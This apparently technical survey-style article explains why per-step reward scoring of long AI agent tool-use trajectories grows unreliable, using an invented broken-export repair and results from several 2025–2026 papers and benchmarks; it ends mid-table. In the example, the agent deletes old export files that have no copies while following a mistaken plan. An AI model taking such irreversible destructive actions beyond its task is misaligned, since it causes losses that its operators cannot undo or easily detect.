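# Process supervision for very long tool-use trajectories: why it becomes unreliable and what has been proposed

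## Long tool-use trajectories and two ways to reward them

Process supervision trains and checks AI systems by scoring every step of an attempt at a task, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. The choice between them matters most for AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by calling software tools such as a file reader, a search engine or a command line. An agent may make tens, hundreds or thousands of these calls before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. A single pass or fail at the end carries little information about any one call, so scoring each step is attractive. But the step scores become harder to get right as the attempt gets longer.

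### The broken export

An invented example will help define the terms. Every night a company's software exports a file of orders for its accountants, and one morning the accountants' program rejects the file. An agent is assigned to repair the export. In calls 1 to 6 it lists the project's folders, reads the error log, opens the export script and runs it to reproduce the fault. These steps are all sound. At call 7 it opens a configuration file that has settings for both the live export and a retired version, and it takes the date format from the retired one. From then until call 52 it builds on this mistake, rewriting the script around the wrong format and changing other modules to match. During this stretch, at call 30, it also searches the project's history for a second cause of the fault and finds none. At call 41 it deletes the old export files, which have no copies. At call 53 it runs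 the project's tests, which fail, and the attempt ends.

A *tool call* is a request in a fixed format that the software around the model carries out. The *observation* is whatever comes back, such as the text of the configuration file. One model response, usually containing one tool call, makes up a *step* (or *turn*) together with its observation, so the export attempt has 53 steps. The *trajectory* is the full record of the attempt: the model's text, its calls and what the tools returned. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, write a trajectory as an alternating sequence of observations *o* and actions *a*. With the user's request as o₀ and the calls numbered from 1, the export trajectory is

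τ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a₅₃, o₅₃)

The *policy* is the model in training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The same request can therefore lead to different trajectories, and each trajectory sampled during training is a *rollout*. In another rollout, the same policy might read the correct block at call 7 and finish the repair by call 25.

Call 7 is the *decisive step* of the failed attempt, which is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The decisive step need not be the first wrong step. For example, if the agent had mistyped a file name at call 4, received an error message and tried again, call 4 would have been wrong but harmless.

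### How long trajectories have become

The *horizon* is the number of steps between the start of a task and the point where someone can check its result. In the export attempt, it was 53. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define it by the task instead of the attempt, as the number of decisions the task requires. They also distinguish horizon from context length, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model can take in at once. A trajectory may be much longer than the context length, because the software around an agent can summarise or drop old material.

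*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) compares the length of agents' trajectories with that of solutions from models that only reason in text. A solution to a school-level maths problem takes around 500 tokens, and a hard competition problem may take 30,000 or more. An agent's trajectory spans 10 to 100 or more turns and routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens per turn.

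Company training runs reach similar sizes. *Forge* (2026), which describes how the Chinese developer MiniMax trained its M2.5 model, reports context lengths of up to 200,000 tokens and tasks where one outcome depends on thousands of actions. At 2,000 tokens a turn, such a context would be full after about a hundred turns. MiniMax's training treats context pruning as one of the agent's actions, so a task can continue past that limit.

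Another, better-known measure is the *time horizon*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is expected to complete at a given success rate, often 50%. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR, that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. Expert hours do not convert into tool calls at a fixed rate, but a job that would take a specialist several days is unlikely to fit into a few dozen calls. The number of steps between one checkable result and the next is therefore likely to grow as models take on longer jobs.

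### One reward or fifty-three

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines process supervision as giving the learner the reward for each step, and outcome supervision as giving it only the total for the whole trajectory. In the export case, outcome supervision supplies one number, a 0 from the failed tests, while process supervision supplies 53, one for each step.

The definition assumes that every step has a true reward that can be revealed. This is nearly true of some tasks, but not of the export task, where reading an error log has no reward and the only specified reward arrives at call 53. Someone has to construct the rewards for the other calls, and those rewards could measure different things. If a score records whether a step was correct, call 20, an edit that writes the wrong date format into the script, should score badly, as should most of the calls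 around it. A score could instead record how much the step changed the chance of success, in which case call 20 should score about zero because call 7 had already done the damage.

The second reading is *credit assignment*, which means deciding how much each step contributed to the result. A *process reward model* (PRM) is any model used to score steps, whether it was trained to do so or only prompted. Zhang regards every PRM as a credit-assignment method, one of several ways to spread a final reward over the steps. That fits how PRMs function during training, but a PRM trained on correctness labels estimates whether a step is correct, which is the first reading, and may be poor at assigning credit.

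### Value, advantage and the GRPO formula

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, has exact terms for contribution. The *value* V(s) of a point in a trajectory is the expected final reward from there on, under a stated policy. Q(s, a) is the expected final reward if the agent takes action *a* at that point and then follows the policy. The *advantage* is the difference:

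A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average at the same point.

Suppose the policy, restarted many times from just before call 7, would repair the export in 40% of attempts. With a reward of 1 for passing tests and 0 for failing, the value at that point is 0.4. After misreading the configuration file, the policy succeeds in only 10% of attempts, when it happens to reopen the file and notice the mistake. The advantage of the misreading is therefore 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. Call 20 barely changes the chance of success, so its advantage is near zero, while a call that reopened the file would have had a large positive advantage. These figures depend on the policy. A model that habitually rechecks its settings would have a higher value after the same mistake, and the mistake would reduce its value by less.

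Nobody knows these values during training, so algorithms estimate them. PPO, long the standard algorithm for training language models by reinforcement, uses a second network that predicts the value at every token. Such a network has to read many thousands of tokens and return a reliable number, which Zhang describes as notoriously difficult to train. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without it. The algorithm samples a group of G rollouts of the same task and compares their final rewards:

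Âᵢ = R(τᵢ) − (1/G) · [R(τ₁) + R(τ₂) + … + R(τ_G)]

Here R(τᵢ) is the final reward of rollout *i*, and Âᵢ is the estimated advantage assigned to every token in it. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the scale of the advantages but not how the rollouts compare.

If four of ten rollouts of the export task pass the tests, the group's mean reward is 0.4, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.6 and each failing one gets −0.4. In the failed attempt with the misread file, call 7 gets −0.4, but so do calls 1 to 6, which were sound, and calls 8 to 53, because the formula has no term to distinguish them. Conversely, a clumsy or pointless call in a passing rollout gets the same 0.6 as the call that solved the problem.

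GRPO nevertheless works, and the same ten rollouts show why. Suppose that all ten begin with the same six calls. Each of those calls receives −0.4 in six rollouts and 0.6 in four, which adds up to zero, so the undeserved penalties cancel. Suppose also that five rollouts misread the file and all fail, while the other five read it correctly and four of them pass. The advantages for the misreading total 5 × (−0.4) = −2, and those for the correct reading total 4 × 0.6 − 0.4 = +2. These totals identify the decisive step, which no single rollout could do. This requires several rollouts to reach the same situation and act differently there. By call 40 of a long task, ten rollouts may be in ten different situations, and averaging out the noise takes many more samples. If every rollout in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal.

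### Step labels in mathematics

Researchers developed process supervision for language models on maths problems, where each line of a written solution is right or wrong. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on grade-school problems and found similar final performance. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, revisited the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Human labellers marked steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a technically valid but poor suggestion. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team deliberately showed labellers solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each contained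 at least one error the PRM had missed.

Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a PRM to predict whether each step was correct, and scored a whole solution by the product of those probabilities. They then sampled many solutions per problem and let the PRM pick one. Its picks were right on 78.2% of a held-out set of competition problems. On more than 200 questions from newer maths and science exams, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of humans to label them, and process supervision again did better. These results concern choosing among finished solutions. The team did not further train the model that wrote the solutions, so they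 did not test whether step rewards would have trained it better.

In this work, supervision stopped at the first incorrect step. This reduced the labelling work and suited mathematics, where one false line can invalidate everything after it, but the rule is awkward for agents. In the export trajectory, labelling would end at call 7 and leave 46 steps without a score. In an attempt with a mistyped file name at call 4, it would end there, before the decisive step.

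Human labels were also expensive. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method described by Zhang, produced them automatically. It samples several continuations from each step of a solution and marks the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. These labels measure whether the model can still reach the answer from that step, which is a rough estimate of value, rather than whether the step itself is true. If one could do the same with the export trajectory, about one continuation in ten would succeed from any point between call 7 and call 40, so a pass mark of one half would mark all of those steps as wrong. Only the drop in success rate from 0.4 to 0.1 between one step and the next identifies call 7.

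### What changes with tools

Continuing a maths solution from the middle requires only the text so far, but an agent's actions change things outside the text, such as files, databases, web sessions and other people's inboxes. Feeding the first 20 steps of the export trajectory back to the model reproduces what it has read, but does not restore the files to their state at call 20. Restoring them requires a snapshot of the whole working environment, which is feasible for a sealed test machine but often impossible for a live website.

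The record may also omit something that determined the result. Zhang proves that it can then be impossible to tell from the data even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent used tool A whenever a hidden setting was on and tool B whenever it was off, and succeeded every time. It may be that A always works and B works only with the setting off, or that B always works and A works only with the setting on. Both possibilities produce the same logs, but A is the better choice under the first and the worse choice under the second. Telling them apart requires either an experiment that restores the situation and tries the other tool, or outside knowledge about how the agent chose.

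Some actions cannot be undone. When the agent deletes the old export files at call 41, it may be following its mistaken plan, and the tests at call 53 may never use those files. If they do not, a reward based only on the tests will not reflect the loss. A judge that scores each step could catch the deletion, but only if it had the information that no copy existed, which may not appear anywhere in the trajectory.

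Exploratory calls are harder to score. The search at call 30 found nothing, so someone reading the finished record could easily mark it as wasted effort. But the agent could not have known the result beforehand, and a competent engineer might well have looked in the same place. The advantage of a search, as defined above, is an average over everything it might have found, given what the agent knew when it made the call, but the record contains only what it did find. A policy will learn to stop searching if the scorer penalizes every empty search, and to search indefinitely if the scorer rewards every search.

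Unlike a line of algebra, call 30 has no standard of correctness of its own. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws the same contrast, since the correctness of a single action in an agent task is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes. Of the 42 papers on credit assignment that Zhang examined in full, 32 propose a mechanism to address this lack of local checks, more than for any other difficulty the survey coded. Step scores for agents therefore often come from the same eventual outcomes they were meant to supplement. A method that infers scores this way still needs enough rollouts, or a good enough model of the task, to identify which of 53 calls caused the failure.

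## Why step scores become less reliable as trajectories lengthen

As a task gets longer, a final reward becomes less informative about each call, while a step score becomes more prone to error. In the export attempt, the failed tests at call 53 are reliable evidence that the whole attempt failed, and they would be equally reliable after 530 calls. But a single result spread over more calls carries less information about each one. A step score applies to one particular call, so length does not dilute it, but several causes of error in step scores grow with length. Step scores computed from final rewards have both weaknesses, because the noise in those rewards carries over into the scores.

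### Noise from the other steps

Suppose that the final reward is the sum of T independent contributions, one from each step, each with variance *v*. We can estimate the effect of call 7 by comparing the final rewards of attempts that acted differently there. Those attempts also differ at the other T − 1 steps, which adds a variance of (T − 1)*v* to every reward. Averaging over N attempts reduces this to (T − 1)*v*/N, so N has to be about T − 1 for the noise to fall to *v*, the variance of call 7's own contribution. A 10-step task therefore needs about 9 attempts, and a 100-step task about 99.

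Independence is a strong assumption, since real steps build on each other, but a similar result holds without it. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, split the reward of any trajectory into the average reward, the effects of the agent's actions and the effects of chance events in the environment:

R = V(s₀) + [A₁ + … + A_T] + [B₁ + … + B_T]

A_t is the advantage of the action at step *t*. B_t is the value of the situation that actually followed, minus the average value of the situations that could have followed the same action. It is negative, for example, when a server happens to time out. Each A_t averages zero over the policy's possible choices, whatever happened earlier, and each B_t averages zero over the environment's possible responses. The terms are therefore uncorrelated even if the steps depend on each other, and as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)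 shows, their variances simply add up:

Var(R) = E[A₁²] + … + E[A_T²] + E[B₁²] + … + E[B_T²]

In a trajectory of T steps, the average step accounts for at most 1/T of the variance in the final reward. If 40% of attempts pass, a pass-or-fail reward has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Over 53 steps, that leaves at most 0.0045 per step on average, so a typical step changes the chance of success by at most about 0.07. Over 100 steps, the typical change is at most about 0.05. The average step's effect therefore shrinks as trajectories lengthen, even though the noise does not grow, because the variance of a pass-or-fail reward never exceeds 0.25.

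Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action falls about a hundredfold between single-turn reasoning and a 100-turn task with a pass-or-fail reward. That is right for the average step if the ratio compares variances, which is equivalent to counting the attempts needed. If it compares typical sizes, it falls only tenfold, the square root of 100. The estimate also treats a single-turn answer as one decision, although Zhang estimates that a hard competition problem takes 20 to 100 reasoning steps. Zhang makes a safer claim later in the survey, that the variance "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier".

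The assumption that all steps contribute equally to the variance matters most. Suppose half of all export attempts misread the configuration file at call 7 and have a 10% chance of success, while the other half read it correctly and have a 70% chance. The average chance is 40%, so the advantage of call 7 is either −0.3 or +0.3. Its average square is 0.09, more than a third of the total variance of 0.24. The other 52 calls contribute less than 0.003 each on average. Dividing the total variance by a step's share gives a rough count of the attempts needed to see its effect, which is about three for call 7 and more than 80 for an average other call. Adding fifty routine calls to the task would not change the figure for call 7, but it would add fifty more calls that could look important by chance.

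The same noise affects step scores derived from final results. A scorer might estimate the chance of success before and after each call by running several continuations from both points. If each step accounts for an equal share of the variance in outcomes, the error in the difference is at least as large as the average step's effect until there are about 20 continuations per point in a 10-step task, or about 200 in a 100-step task. With far fewer, the measured difference is mostly chance. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that step-level methods in agent training commonly over-reward rare actions that happened to precede a success. For example, if only one of ten rollouts tries an unusual command and that rollout passes, the command has an apparent success rate of 100%.

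### Noise in the training update

The sample counts above concern the effect of one step. A training update combines all the steps, and its noise behaves differently. In basic policy-gradient training, the update from one trajectory is the difference between the final reward and a reference level, called the *baseline*, multiplied by a sum of T terms. Each term is the direction in which to change the model to make one action more likely. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) describes the variance of this sum as growing in proportion to length, like that of a random walk. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) also derives approximately linear growth under stated assumptions, but only for the part of the variance that comes from these terms. The update's total variance may grow faster or slower.

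GRPO's baseline also adds noise. The baseline is the group's average reward, which estimates the chance of success at the start of the task, but GRPO uses it for every later step. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the extra variance from a poor baseline is proportional to the squared distance between that baseline and the best one, which is close to the value at the current step. For calls after the misreading in the export task, the value is 0.1 and the group's average is 0.4. The reward has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the mismatch doubles it by adding (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09. For these calls, GRPO's baseline adds more variance than using no baseline, which is equivalent to a baseline of zero and would add only 0.01.

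Jiang and colleagues tested whether the mismatch grows with length by training search agents with different turn limits and grouping situations in which the environment had returned identical observations. The gap between a situation's value and the single baseline could become much larger as the limit rose. GRPO was stable on shorter interactions but prone to sudden collapse on longer ones, whereas PPO, which learns value estimates, stayed stable but improved more slowly. MiniMax reports similar instability in industrial-scale training of large models, where sparse rewards over very long contexts produced noisy gradients.

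*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) analyses tasks in which every step must be right. If each step succeeds 95% of the time given that the earlier ones did, 60% of 10-step attempts succeed, but only 0.6% of 100-step attempts do. With a reward only at the end, the useful signal is proportional to that success rate, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the paper's model, correct rewards for every step reduce this growth to linear.

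Even multiplying the step accuracies can be too optimistic. Motwani and colleagues chained school maths problems so that each needed the previous answer. A small model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.8% of chains of three, but it solved 35.1% and 20.1%. In agent tasks, however, an agent can often notice a mistake and recover, as with the mistyped file name at call 4. A task with many chances to recover is closer to the additive case than to the chain. The case for step rewards is strongest where steps do form a chain, but the analysis assumes that those rewards are correct.

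### False alarms

A step judge can become less useful as trajectories lengthen even if its accuracy per step stays the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge catches 80% of decisive errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and each failed attempt has one decisive error and is otherwise sound.

| Steps in the attempt | Correct flags expected | False flags expected | Share of flags that are right |
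|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 53 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 24% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 4.95 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 49.95 | 1.6% |

The number of correct flags stays the same because there is still only one error to find, while the expected number of false flags rises with every sound step. For 64% of its flags to be right at 100 steps, the judge would have to flag only about 0.45% of sound steps, one-eleventh of its original false-alarm rate. Raising the catch rate hardly helps, since even a judge that caught every decisive error would be right in only 17% of its flags at 100 steps.

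If only the judge's first flag counts, as in mathematics, its accuracy depends on where the error lies. When the decisive error is at call 7, the judge gets there without a false alarm 74% of the time and then flags the error 80% of the time, so its first flag is correct in 59% of attempts. When the error is at call 70, the first flag is correct in only about 2%.

This argument depends on decisive errors being rare. If a 100-step attempt contained ten decisive errors, 64% of flags would again be correct. Zhang expects them to be rare, arguing that most actions in an agent's trajectory are routine and that a small fraction of decision points accounts for a disproportionate share of the difference between success and failure. The example also treats every call after the decisive error as sound. In the export attempt, calls 8 to 52 build on a wrong date format, and a judge may reasonably flag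 many of them, but those flags don't help find the decisive error at call 7.

The harm from false flags in training depends on their pattern. Random false flags add noise, but they lower the scores of all sound actions about equally and mostly cancel out over many rollouts. If the judge always flags the same kind of sound step, such as a search that returns nothing, the errors do not cancel out, however many rollouts there are.

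### Effects that arrive late

Some steps are useful only because of what happens much later. In another attempt at the export task, the agent might copy the old export files to a second folder at call 3. The copy doesn't help with the repair at the time, but it saves the task if the agent deletes the originals at call 41 and discovers at call 43 that it needs them. If the agent never needs them, the copy is just a harmless precaution.

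The definition of advantage covers this case. If one attempt in twenty would fail without the copy and pass with it, making the copy raises the chance of success by 0.05. But that number is hard to estimate at call 3. A scorer that measures immediate progress gives the copy no credit and instead credits the call that restores the files.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a short version of the delay in search agents, where a search may only return a list of links and the evidence appears when a later call opens one of them. The method scores progress towards the known answer. To pass some credit back to the search, it averages progress over a window of the next few steps, with less weight on later ones. In the export task, a five-step window starting at call 3 would end long before the rescue. A 41-step window would reach it, but would also include the gains and setbacks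 of all the calls in between, bringing back the noise that step scores are meant to remove.

Learned value estimates have a related weakness. A common way to train them is to adjust each step's estimate towards the next step's, so information about a rescue at call 43 has to pass back through 40 estimates, any of which may distort it. Zhang concludes that temporal distance makes both this approach and sampled continuations less effective. The final reward avoids this problem because it includes every effect, early or late, that reached the result before the check, although it does not show where the effect came from.

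### What the record leaves out

A step scorer usually works from a record of the attempt, which covers only part of the environment. As Zhang notes, an agent sees the results of its database queries but not the database itself, and learns what a folder contains only by listing it. A web page may also depend on session data or server-side rules that never appear in the text. In the export attempt, the record doesn't show whether the files deleted at call 41 had copies.

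Gaps in the agent's information also make it unclear whether a wrong action was a poor decision. It may have been the best choice available to an agent that lacked some fact and had no way to get it. Zhang finds that most current credit-assignment methods do not distinguish these cases, and score the result of an action instead of the quality of the decision given what the agent knew.

Long tasks create further gaps because the software around the agent cannot keep the full history in context. Chen and colleagues note that summarising or discarding earlier material carries some risk to correctness. MiniMax describes agents that drop intermediate results, summarise their own work or rewrite their history. Suppose that at call 30 the export agent replaces its early steps with the note "date format confirmed from configuration file", omitting that the format came from the settings for the retired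 export. A scorer that reads only the shortened history cannot find the decisive error because the evidence is gone.

Giving the scorer the full log restores what the summary dropped, but not what the agent's tools never displayed. The log may also be very long. MiniMax reports that models lose track of critical information as reasoning and redundant observations accumulate, even within their context limit. It describes this in agents, but a judge built from a similar model may well have the same problem when reading the same log.

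For agents that operate a computer through its screen, the full record is a series of images, which take up far more memory than text. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* that evaluators often shrink the screenshots to make them fit. Most of the screen stays the same between steps, and success may depend on a small text edit, a change in the cursor's focus or a brief dialog box. Shrinking the screenshots can remove these cues. Keeping only the final screen saves more space but loses anything that appeared and then vanished.

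### Scores from an older policy

*AgentPRM* (2025), which trains a process reward model for agents, defines a step's score as Q(s, a), the value of taking that step under a specified policy. As training changes the policy, the score gradually stops reflecting the step's value for the model being trained.

Suppose the export agent learns to recheck its settings before it finishes. Its chance of success after a misreading rises from 10% to 35%, while its chance after a correct reading stays at 70%. If it still misreads the file half the time, its chance of success before call 7 is now 52.5%, so a misreading lowers that chance by 17.5 percentage points instead of 30. A scorer fitted to the earlier policy therefore overstates the harm. It was also trained on few examples of the recheck, which may now be one of the most useful actions.

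Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write the error of a step score as a sum of two parts. Let *r* be the score, q₁ the true chance of success under the policy that produced the training labels, and q₂ the true chance under the policy now in use:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracket is the scorer's own error, which better training could reduce. The second is the mismatch between the policies, which remains even if the scorer is perfect for the original policy.

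One study used maths problems with images to measure two sources of error in step scores: the scorer's own mistakes and a change in the policy being scored. To isolate the scorer's own error, the researchers tested it on labels from the original policy. The errors were centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were substantially larger on a set of geometry problems held out of training. The researchers then switched to a weaker model, ran 16 continuations from each partial solution and compared the model's success rate with the score. The scores were too high on average, more so on unfamiliar problems, where the scorer's own error probably contributed as well. During agent training the policy usually improves, so an old score is more likely to be too low. Improvement is rarely uniform, so it also changes which steps look good. A shift that affected every situation equally would cancel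 out of the differences between steps.

Policy drift affects long trajectories more than short ones. If an update changed the policy's choice at each step with 2% probability, independently of the other steps, about 82% of 10-step attempts would stay the same, but only 13% of 100-step attempts would. The rest would diverge and could reach situations that the scorer has never seen. Slow rollouts may add to the problem. MiniMax reports that completion times range from seconds to hours, and that training on whichever attempts finish first fills the early data with short, easy tasks. A scorer fitted to that data would have seen few long attempts.

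*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compares a critic that keeps learning alongside the agent with one that stays frozen. Agents trained with the frozen critic ended up performing worse. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, they did well early in training, then improved more slowly and fell behind. The proposed explanation is that the agent's typical failures changed while the critic's advice did not. The critics gave the agent written comments for revising its attempt rather than numerical scores, so the experiment supports drift as a cause but does not measure the error in step scores. Final rewards avoid drift, since a test suite applies equally to the old policy and the new one.

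### When the log cannot settle the sign

The causes so far make step scores inaccurate, but in some cases the log isn't even enough to determine whether a step's credit is positive or negative, as the two-tool example in the previous section illustrated. Zhang's proof uses a hidden fair coin Z with values 0 and 1. The recorded history is identical for both values, the agent's action always equals Z, and the reward is always 1.

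The log therefore shows action 1 in half the attempts and action 0 in the other half, and every attempt succeeded. To tell which action is better, we would also need to know what would have happened if the agent had taken action 0 when the coin was 1, and action 1 when it was 0. The log does not contain those results, so it is consistent with both of the following worlds.

| Hidden coin | What the log shows | Other action in the first world | Other action in the second world |
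|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | action 1, reward 1 | action 0 would earn 0 | action 0 would earn 1 |
| 0 | action 0, reward 1 | action 1 would earn 1 | action 1 would earn 0 |

In the first world, action 1 always earns 1 and action 0 earns 1 only half the time, so choosing action 1 over action 0 is worth +½ on average. In the second world the two actions' rewards are swapped, so the same choice is worth −½. A million more log entries would show the same even split and the same rewards, and a more capable judge would have no additional information to use. If a wrong guess in the first world led training to teach the agent always to take action 0, the agent's success rate would fall from 100% to 50%.

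The construction requires the agent's choice to depend on something that affects the result but is missing from the log. This is plausible when the agent saw a screenshot and the log kept only text, when a summary replaced what the agent had read, or when the log comes from people whose reasons nobody recorded. It is less plausible in ordinary reinforcement learning with complete records, where the model chooses at random with probabilities that depend only on its input. If the log contains that whole input and the randomness is independent of the environment, the action cannot depend on a hidden coin. Comparing the average results of two actions from the same input then gives the right sign, provided that the policy sometimes takes each. This agrees with the conditions Zhang sets for learning from logs, but in a long task the same input may never occur twice, so there are again too few samples.

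The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in real logs. Step scores can still be useful in these cases because they may predict success well. In the coin example, predicting success after either action would be correct every time, but it would not indicate which action to prefer.

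## How accurately people and models judge individual steps

Researchers measure errors in step scores by having people label the steps of recorded trajectories and counting how often a model gives the same labels. Models label the steps of short trajectories fairly well, but they often miss the step where an attempt first went wrong. The few results on longer trajectories are much worse. People also disagree about which step caused a long trajectory to fail, and many failures have no single decisive step.

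### A label for every step

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for all 8,509 steps of 1,000 agent trajectories. Five models produced the trajectories by attempting 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks. HotpotQA consists of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, GAIA involves web research, BFCL tests sequences of function calls, and in τ²-Bench an agent serves a simulated customer.

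The annotators labeled a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. In the export attempt, reading the error log would get +1, the empty search at call 30 would probably get 0, and the misreading at call 7 would get −1. An *error-propagation rule* extended the −1 to every later step that depended on the mistake, until the agent corrected it or started an unrelated subtask. Most of calls 8 to 52 would therefore also get −1, including call 20, even though its advantage is close to zero, so these labels record correctness rather than credit.

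Because of the propagation rule, the label counts also can't show whether failures come from many separate mistakes or from one. In failed attempts, 32% to 65% of steps were labeled −1, depending on the benchmark. Fan and colleagues conclude that failures come from an accumulation of local mistakes rather than a single wrong action, but one early mistake can also produce a long run of −1 labels.

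Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most steps are correct. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.767, which implies a chance agreement of about 53%.

The annotators could also see an official solution and labels from three language models, which may have pulled them towards the same answers. A separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the model labels and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues infer that the model labels introduced little bias. But 84% is probably a better estimate than 89% of how often people agree without seeing model labels.

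### How close the models come

Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its reasoning mode did best of the 20 models tested, all from early 2026 or before, matching 81.6% of the step labels. That is about two points below the fresh group of annotators, though on a different sample. The best open model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, matched 68.5%. The benchmark's counts imply that a judge could match roughly 63% by calling every step correct, and eight of the models, all open, scored lower than that.

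Models were worse at finding the first wrong step. The best one was correct on 65.8% of trajectories, but this includes trajectories with no errors, where a judge is correct if it flags nothing. Nearly half of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, and these contained few wrong steps. The best model's accuracy is probably lower on trajectories that do contain an error.

The best model's results on the four benchmarks show how the two measures can diverge. The average trajectory length can be estimated from the published counts.

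| Benchmark | Average steps | Step labels matched | First error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3.6 | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| GAIA | 6.5 | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| BFCL | 10.4 | 81.8% | 64.0% |
| τ²-Bench | 14.2 | 83.4% | 63.6% |

The benchmarks differ in more than length, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length. But a judge that labels a larger share of steps correctly may still fail to find the mistake. The later the first error comes, the more chances the judge has to wrongly flag an earlier step, as the arithmetic in the previous section showed.

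The best closed model and the best open model both labeled steps "correct" too often, the open one more so. Neutral steps were the hardest to label. The models usually mislabeled them as correct, though they also confused them with errors. Fan and colleagues explain that the usefulness of a neutral step often depends on what happens later, such as whether the agent uses a document it retrieved. Rewards from such a judge would tend to be too high for steps that achieve nothing.

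Training can improve a judge considerably. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on 800 of the trajectories, rewarding it for matching the human labels. On the other 200, the share of its labels that matched rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

### Using step labels to choose an attempt

Matching human labels is useful only if the labels help with some further task. Fan and colleagues tested whether such labels help choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA task. Five models acted as judges, using four selection rules. They chose the first attempt they predicted would succeed, the one with the most steps labeled correct, the one with the highest share of steps labeled correct, or the one with the best step labels among those they predicted would succeed.

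| Judge | Predicted success only | Two-stage | Most correct steps | Highest share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 37.7% | 43.4% | 41.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.9% | 50.9% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 56.6% | 64.2% | 50.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 58.5% | 49.1% | 54.7% |

Step labels on their own helped the two Qwen judges and hurt the other three, which were already better at predicting success. One likely reason is that a count of correct steps favours longer attempts. The share of correct steps can instead favour shorter ones. The smallest agent in the benchmark succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks, before making many mistakes.

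The two-stage rule beat predicted success for all five judges, but some of the gains were tiny. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, in which case DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini each gained one task. A majority vote among the eight answers would have scored 49.1%, and only three judges beat that even with the two-stage rule. A perfect selector would have scored 77.4%.

The results also depended on how the labels were defined. When the judges scored each step independently, without the propagation rule, the two-stage result fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for plain DeepSeek-V3.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that the propagation rule helps only when the judge can reliably trace errors.

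### Choosing between two actions

Each of the 984 test cases in *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains the history of an attempt and a choice between a correct next action and a plausible but wrong one, so random guessing scores 50%.

Li and colleagues produced the wrong actions in two ways. In *offline sampling*, a model followed a known good solution up to some step and then proposed its own next action. If that action differed in substance from the known solution, they used it as the wrong option. This method isolates single mistakes, but a different action may be just as good. In *online sampling*, a model attempted the whole task, and for each failure a language model picked the first wrong step and wrote a correction. Three other models checked whether the supposedly correct action was better. Li and colleagues discarded cases that all three rejected, and people reviewed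 some of the cases on which the models disagreed. In a random sample of 100 verified cases, human judgments agreed with the outcome 96% of the time.

The table compares commercial models with a small Qwen3 model before and after it was trained as a judge. Each column covers one of the four benchmarks that supplied the tasks.

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
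| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
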